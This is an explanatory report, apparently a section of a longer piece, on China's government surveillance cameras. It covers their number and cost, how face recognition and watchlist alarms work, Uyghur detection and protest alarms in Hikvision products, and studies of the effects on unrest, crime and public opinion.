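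That is probably too high, because governments also spend heavily on storage and software, which sales figures include along with cameras. A reasonable range for government-owned cameras in 2018 is therefore about 20 million to 170 million, and the local records suggest the number is in the lower part of that range. State media's figure of 20 million for Skynet is at least plausible.

### Comparison with other countries

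When all cameras are counted, China's number per person is less exceptional than its reputation suggests. IHS Markit's figures for 2018 give one camera for every 4.1 people in China and one for every 4.6 in the United States, which had 70 million cameras. Taiwan had one for every 5.5 people, Britain one for every 6.5 and Singapore one for every 7.1. The order is uncertain because other estimates put the United States ahead of China per person.

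China and the United States differ mainly in who owns the cameras. In the United States, cameras were most common in shops, hotels, restaurants and offices, according to CBS News' *Video surveillance in U.S. described as on par with China*, while the Chinese government paid for large numbers in public spaces. City surveillance accounted for 4.5 times as large a share of cameras in China as in the United States.

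Police access differs too. Charles Rollet of IPVM told ChinaFile that American police mostly get private footage after an event, although some private cameras connect to them directly. St. Louis, for instance, ran about 400 of its own cameras and linked about 200 private feeds to police headquarters, for a combined 3.75 cameras per square kilometre.

According to ChinaFile, Shishan would have needed more than 33,000 cameras to meet its standard for full coverage, 100 per square kilometre. The standard is easy to check, but it measures how many cameras a town has bought rather than the area they film, so officials could meet it with cameras that film the same corner or no longer work.

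### What the programs cost

ChinaFile found that contracts mentioning Sharp Eyes awarded between 2016 and 2020 totaled more than RMB 14 billion ($2.1 billion). Its *State of Surveillance* (2020) reports that the central government distributed RMB 3.1 billion ($463 million, misprinted in the article as $463,000) to Sharp Eyes projects between 2015 and the end of 2017. The central government's five-year plan projected that 250 model cities would allocate RMB 10 billion by 2020.

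Analysts think Chinese authorities spent RMB 300 billion on the first generation of surveillance equipment and its installation, mainly in the mid-2010s, according to the *Financial Times* article *China overhauls world’s biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* (Olcott, 2026). That is far more than all the spending described above. The gap is partly because ChinaFile's total leaves out other programs and any contract that did not name Sharp Eyes. But Olcott does not name the analysts or explain their method, so the larger figure is hard to check.

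Camera prices allow another rough test of the totals. Yaodu, a town in Sichuan, budgeted RMB 900,000 for 175 cameras with video analysis, or about RMB 5,100 each. At that price, RMB 300 billion would pay for about 58 million cameras. Prices vary widely between projects, but the result again suggests that governments own tens of millions of cameras rather than 700 million.

### Old and broken cameras

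A camera in the statistics may not be working. Estimates based on shipments count a camera until the end of its assumed life, even if it failed years earlier, and procurement records provide no way to remove it from the count. No national figure for broken or offline cameras seems to exist.

The problem appears to be substantial. A person familiar with Hikvision's business told Olcott that the current cameras, mostly from the mid-2010s, needed upgrading after years of weather damage, particularly from hot and humid summers. The source has an interest in selling new cameras, but the age of the existing ones is consistent with the claim. Lingchuan's 95 percent threshold for working feeds also shows that at least one county expects some to be down at any time.

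At Lingchuan's rate of about RMB 816 per feed, upkeep for 20 million cameras would cost about RMB 16 billion a year, more than the total of all the Sharp Eyes awards that ChinaFile counted over five years. Shanghai Jiading District Government Procurement Center (2025) set a budget of RMB 18.8 million over three years for Anting's video service, including equipment and software.

Many local governments may struggle to pay such bills. Some have paid suppliers late or not at all, Olcott reports, and a person with direct knowledge said payment problems had led Hikvision to withdraw from five contracts in Xinjiang in 2024. Newer cameras can cost up to three times as much as older models. The 12 recent upgrade tenders the *Financial Times* reviewed had budgets of only about RMB 1 million to RMB 10 million per district. Some authorities are keeping their old cameras and replacing the servers behind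 them.

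## How has automated video analysis changed police work?

Without automated analysis, police mostly use cameras after a crime, when an officer who knows roughly when and where it happened watches the recording. Software lets police search stored footage for a particular face or car. It can also alert them as soon as that person or car appears on camera, even if nobody has reported a crime.

### From a face to an alarm

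When a camera films a passer-by, software finds the face in the picture. A neural network, a program trained on many example photographs, then turns the face into a long list of numbers. Two photographs of the same person should produce similar lists.

The system compares the new list with the lists for every face on a watchlist. A common measure is cosine similarity:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

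Here a and b are the two lists. The top of the fraction multiplies each number in a by the number in the same position in b and adds the results, and the bottom corrects for the overall size of the numbers. The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the faces. If the result passes a threshold the operator set, the system raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more people on the watchlist but also flags more strangers who look like them.

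The software reads number plates and identifies each vehicle's make and colour. ChinaFile found a notice from Liaoning province that required a system to recognise more than 100 car brands, with 97 percent certainty by day and 93 percent at night. Officials in Shishan, in Guangdong, asked for software to spot suspiciously similar plates, because criminals use stickers to alter characters.

The system can store sightings with their time and place even when there is no alarm. Some buyers wanted officers to be able to select several stored pictures of one person and have the software map the person's route. Such a route has gaps wherever no camera got a clear view, and a wrong match adds a place the person never went to the route.

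All of this works with any camera that has a high enough resolution, so police could use more cameras for face recognition than were sold for that purpose.

### What local officials asked for

Face recognition spread quickly in the late 2010s. The phrase "human face" appeared in one of the contract awards ChinaFile collected from 2009, about 350 from 2018 and 470 from 2019.

Xiqiao, also in Guangdong, planned 300 face-recognition cameras in 2019. According to ChinaFile, the town's stability maintenance office reasoned that violence, robbery and arson come from human interaction, so it wanted cameras wherever people go to meet their daily needs. The sites included grocery stores, kindergartens, cinemas and a martial arts gym. Officials favoured places where people queue, because a camera there can film one face at a time. A tourist climbing the local mountain would pass at least ten cameras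 that could record her face.

Other places bought far fewer cameras for face recognition. Chongxin, a county in Gansu province, sought nearly 400 cameras in the same year but listed only five as suitable for it. Three were for the bus station and two for a temple that attracts tourists.

Some buyers wanted separate watchlists for different kinds of targets. In July 2019 the Party's political and legal affairs commission in Xiaoshan, a district of Hangzhou, bought a system that could hold up to 999 watchlists, each with its own alarm threshold. Police could accept more false alarms when looking for a murder suspect than for a petty thief. The district may have used only a few of the lists. Police in Luchuan, a county in Guangxi, asked for five lists with different alarms, and for software that could detect wigs and fake moustaches.

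Other alerts don't need a watchlist. Dozens of notices specified systems that detect a vehicle entering a town, county or city for the first time. Shishan's officials called such vehicles "relatively suspicious" because fleeing suspects use false plates. In 2016, officials in a district of Jinan wanted the system to automatically text police a warning. Most of the drivers it flagged would presumably be ordinary visitors, but local officials had already learned to watch for outsiders through grid management.

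Two counties in Gansu asked for a system that would give everyone it filmed a daily risk score. Risk signs in such systems included entering an area for the first time, appearing in a "high-risk zone" and entering without leaving. Their requests used identical wording, which the counties may have copied from a supplier or a shared template.

Police in Xiangfang, a district of Harbin in the north-east, made the most ambitious request in 2017. They wanted to combine phone data, rail tickets, hotel stays and bank transactions, and to link people who had used the same hotel or internet café. They also wanted a module trained on old case files on terrorism and violence that would classify "all people" to find those who might commit such crimes. Very few people commit these crimes, so even a good model would mostly flag people who never will.

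The *New York Times* conducted a second large review using documents from ChinaFile, so the two reviews are not independent. *Four Takeaways From a Times Investigation Into China's Expanding Surveillance State* (Qian, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 100,000 bidding documents and found that phone-tracking devices were now everywhere. A longer *Times* article from the same month, *An Invisible Cage*, covered systems for predicting crime and protest. The version in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser calls the new technologies "largely unproven".

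### Who counts as a key person

Key persons are people whom police list for special attention, and many are not suspected of any crime. In 2019 a Party commission in one Gansu city listed former prisoners, people serving sentences in the community, drug users, people with serious mental disorders, "key youths" and petitioners (citizens who take complaints about local officials to higher authorities). The list ended with "etc.", which left officials free to add others.

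The political scientist Jennifer Pan describes key persons as would-be protesters and dissidents whom the regime wants to round up or at least monitor. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) similarly describes "Police Cloud" as a set of data systems for tracking activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities, including people with what the authorities call "extreme thoughts". The same alarm can therefore help police find a fugitive or stop someone from delivering a complaint.

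### Uyghur detection in Chengmai

Officials outside Xinjiang also asked for software that sorts people by ethnicity. ChinaFile found several notices from Guangxi and Beijing for systems that could identify whether a person was Uyghur.

A December 2022 contract from Chengmai, a county in Hainan, covers 210 Hikvision cameras, along with drones and routers, according to The Register (2023). It also specifies Hikvision software that sorts people into the categories "unknown", "non-minority" and "Uyghur". The Register reported that Hikvision received $6 million under the contract, but according to a correction in The China Project, the contract did not go directly to Hikvision and only specified its products.

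Hikvision told The Register that its products have no minority recognition function and that it has not developed one since 2018. It had earlier told the Danish newspaper *Politiken* that it removed the function through a firmware update and had never focused on a single ethnic group. IPVM's *Hikvision Admits Minority Recognition, Now Claims Canceled* disputes the claim that Hikvision never focused on one group. In 2019 IPVM had found a page on Hikvision's website for a camera that was supposed to distinguish Uyghurs from Han Chinese with at least 90 percent accuracy. Hikvision deleted the page, and it gave *Politiken* no proof that it had removed the function.

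The contract is hard to reconcile with Hikvision's denial, because it lists Uyghur detection as part of the product's "standard configuration" four years after the company said it had stopped. But whoever drew up the contract could have copied an old product description, so the contract alone does not prove that Hikvision delivered the function.

### Alarms for protest

Hikvision also sells Infovision IoT, a platform that police use to manage cameras and respond to incidents. Bhuiyan (2022) reported in *Police in China can track protests by enabling ‘alarms’ on Hikvision software* that the platform's technical guide listed at least nine types of alarm related to protest, including "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" and threats to petition. The guide listed these alongside alarms for gambling and fire hazards. Hikvision's website also listed alarms for "religion" and for Falun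 Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, until IPVM contacted the company. Hikvision declined to comment.

The guide does not show that Hikvision's cameras can recognise a protest. Charles Rollet of IPVM explained that an officer could report an event under a numbered code, which could then trigger an alarm for the rest of the department. At least some of the alarms may therefore work like emergency dispatch categories. They still help police respond quickly to a protest, and Hikvision chose to include them.

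Other products are marketed as able to detect protests automatically. In 2021 Dahua, Hikvision's main rival, launched software that raises an alarm when someone unfurls a banner. According to Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled*, it is not known which police forces use it. Several local governments have also sought cameras that measure crowd density and raise an alarm at an "abnormal" gathering. Such alarms could be used to prevent crushes as well as demonstrations.

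### What 99.8 percent accuracy would mean

Chinese state media have said that Skynet can scan the country's whole population in one second with 99.8 percent accuracy. That accuracy figure could be the share of test photographs that the software matched to the right person, perhaps using clear pictures taken from the front. Police need to know how often the system raises an alarm for someone who is not on the watchlist and how often it misses someone who is, but neither rate can be worked out from the 99.8 percent figure.

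Suppose, for illustration, that the false-alarm rate is 0.2 percent. If a million people who are not on the watchlist walk past the cameras, the system raises 2,000 false alarms. If 100 people on the watchlist also walk past and the system recognises 90 of them, 90 of the 2,090 alarms, or about 4 percent, are correct.

Longer watchlists produce more false alarms, because every added face is another chance of a wrong match. If two strangers have a one in ten million chance of matching, a watchlist of 20,000 people gives a false-alarm rate of about 0.2 percent per face scanned. With a database of 1.4 billion people, each face scanned would produce about 140 wrong matches. At that error rate, a search of the whole population could give an officer a list of candidates but could not identify a stranger by itself.

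Police can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for. They can also check a match against other data. Officials in at least six provincial-level areas sought devices that pick up identifying signals from nearby phones, sometimes to install beside cameras. A face match and a phone signal that both identify the same person are much better evidence than either alone.

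### Where tracking breaks down

A watchlist works only with cameras that have access to it, so tracking may stop at the county border. Police in Gansu were still trying to give officers at provincial, city and county level access to the same information. Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch told ChinaFile that her organisation had documented purchases of equipment for Police Cloud but knew much less about whether the authorities had connected the data.

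The case of Xu Zhiyong, a civil rights lawyer, shows how hard it is to judge the system from outside. He hid for nearly two months, going out to eat and exercise but not using a mobile phone, until the authorities detained him in February 2020. The cameras evidently did not lead police to him at once, but they may have helped police find him eventually. Wang said that finding proof that digital surveillance led to a particular arrest was "like trying to find a needle in the sea".

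### Effects on protest and police staffing

The best evidence that the technology has an effect comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023). The four economists compared 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with 28,023 contracts between public security agencies and makers of face-recognition AI. They found that local agencies bought more AI in the quarter after unrest.

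This makes the effect of AI hard to measure, because the places with the most AI may also be the most prone to protest. The economists therefore estimated how much local weather, such as thunder and rain, made unrest more or less likely. They then checked whether the same weather led to less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police AI.

An increase of one standard deviation in a prefecture's past AI purchases reduced the effect of unrest-favouring weather on unrest by about a quarter. AI and high-resolution cameras together reduced it by about half. Cameras alone made no difference, nor did AI bought by bodies outside public security, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that the result merely reflects richer or better-run places.

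The study's main estimate is only marginally significant in the simplest version of the analysis, though it is firmer once the economists account for population. They identified AI contracts by checking suppliers against a list of 7,837 firms that includes Hikvision, so they could have missed software bought through system integrators. The study also cannot show whether police deterred protesters, detained them beforehand or did something else.

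Beraja and colleagues also found that police forces hired fewer people in the year after they bought AI, and that a larger share of the new recruits went into desk jobs instead of patrol. The software seems to have replaced some work on the street and created some desk work, since somebody has to check the alarms.

Policing still depends heavily on people. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China's surveillance relies more on Party organisation and human informants than on technology. ChinaFile's *The Police's Strength Is Limited, but the People's Strength Is Boundless* describes the police as undersized and underfunded, with volunteers who direct traffic stops, mediate disputes and sometimes catch suspects. Both accounts fit the staffing result, since a force short of officers has the most to gain from labour-saving software.

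### Crime and public opinion

There is also evidence that cameras reduce crime. *Keeping an eye on the villain* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied Chinese cities between 2014 and 2019 and found that crime fell faster where cameras were denser. High-crime cities may buy more cameras, which would distort a simple comparison, so the study used the earlier presence of local camera manufacturers to predict how many cameras a city would install. It estimated that preventing one crime cost about $6,373.

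The method works only if having a camera manufacturer nearby does not affect crime in some other way, such as by providing jobs. However, the drop was larger for crimes committed in public view, as one would expect if the cameras were responsible. Chinese crime data also need to be treated with caution because actual crime is much higher than official statistics indicate, according to ChinaFile. The study measured the effect of cameras and did not isolate how much automated analysis added.

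The two studies are compatible even though one found that cameras alone had no effect on unrest. A thief has reason to fear an ordinary recording because police can review it once the victim reports the theft. Identifying people in a crowd of protesters takes far more work without software.

In a 2019 survey by the Nandu Personal Information Protection Research Centre in Beijing, about two-thirds of respondents agreed that face recognition had made places such as public transport, schools and shopping areas safer. But 80 percent worried about poor data security, and 57 percent worried that someone could track their movements. Respondents chose whether to take part, so the figures may not represent the whole population.

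*The heterogeneous impact of public security cameras on safety perceptions in cities* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a better sample, combining police camera contracts from 290 cities with a national household survey from 2016 and 2018. Local residents felt safer in cities that spent more on cameras, but migrants did not, unless they had close ties in their neighbourhood. The size of the effect is unclear because the figure in the study's summary is about 100 times what its results table implies.

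People can feel safer from crime and still fear the state. Xiao Qiang, who studies technology and human rights at the University of California, Berkeley, told ChinaFile that people who know the government is collecting data on them begin to censor themselves. One man described in the *New York Times* investigation turns off his phones, pays in cash and buys train tickets to false destinations.

### Searching video with words

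The newest change is that police can search footage using a written description. Older software could search only for features its makers had defined in advance. The guide to Hikvision's police platform, for example, lists hair length, glasses, coat colour and whether a person is smiling. A large AI model trained on both pictures and text can compare a description directly with stored images. An officer could type "man in a red coat pushing a bicycle" and get the closest matches, without a name, a photograph or a watchlist.

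Hikvision has sold more than 100,000 of its text-search products since March 2025, the Chinese business news outlet Yicai reported in July 2026. The company supplied the figure and did not say how many went to police. It sells its large-model technology in more than 90 industries, so many of the buyers were probably businesses. Text search can also run on servers that process footage from existing cameras, which suits local governments that are not replacing their cameras.

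Researchers want to use the new models for prediction too. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that combines cameras, sound sensors and official reports to warn police as an incident begins. If the system misses an incident, it reviews the recordings to improve. AsiaNews (2026) reports that a university in Chongqing designed a system for government offices that alerts police when it detects strong emotions in petitioners' faces and voices. It was unclear how many such systems the authorities would use.

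Manufacturers made similar promises at a police equipment exhibition in Beijing in June 2026. Tiandy, a camera maker from Tianjin, demonstrated a camera that it said could measure the heart rate, blood pressure and blood oxygen of up to six people in about ten seconds (Zhang, 2026, *The Chinese AI police tech aimed at physical, psychological and emotional states*). The company claimed more than 90 percent accuracy and recommended the camera for areas where people wait for interrogation. It said the technology could also flag officers who leave a detainee unattended or question someone alone. Exhibitors said their products would help forces short of frontline officers. These sales demonstrations do not show that any police force had bought the equipment.
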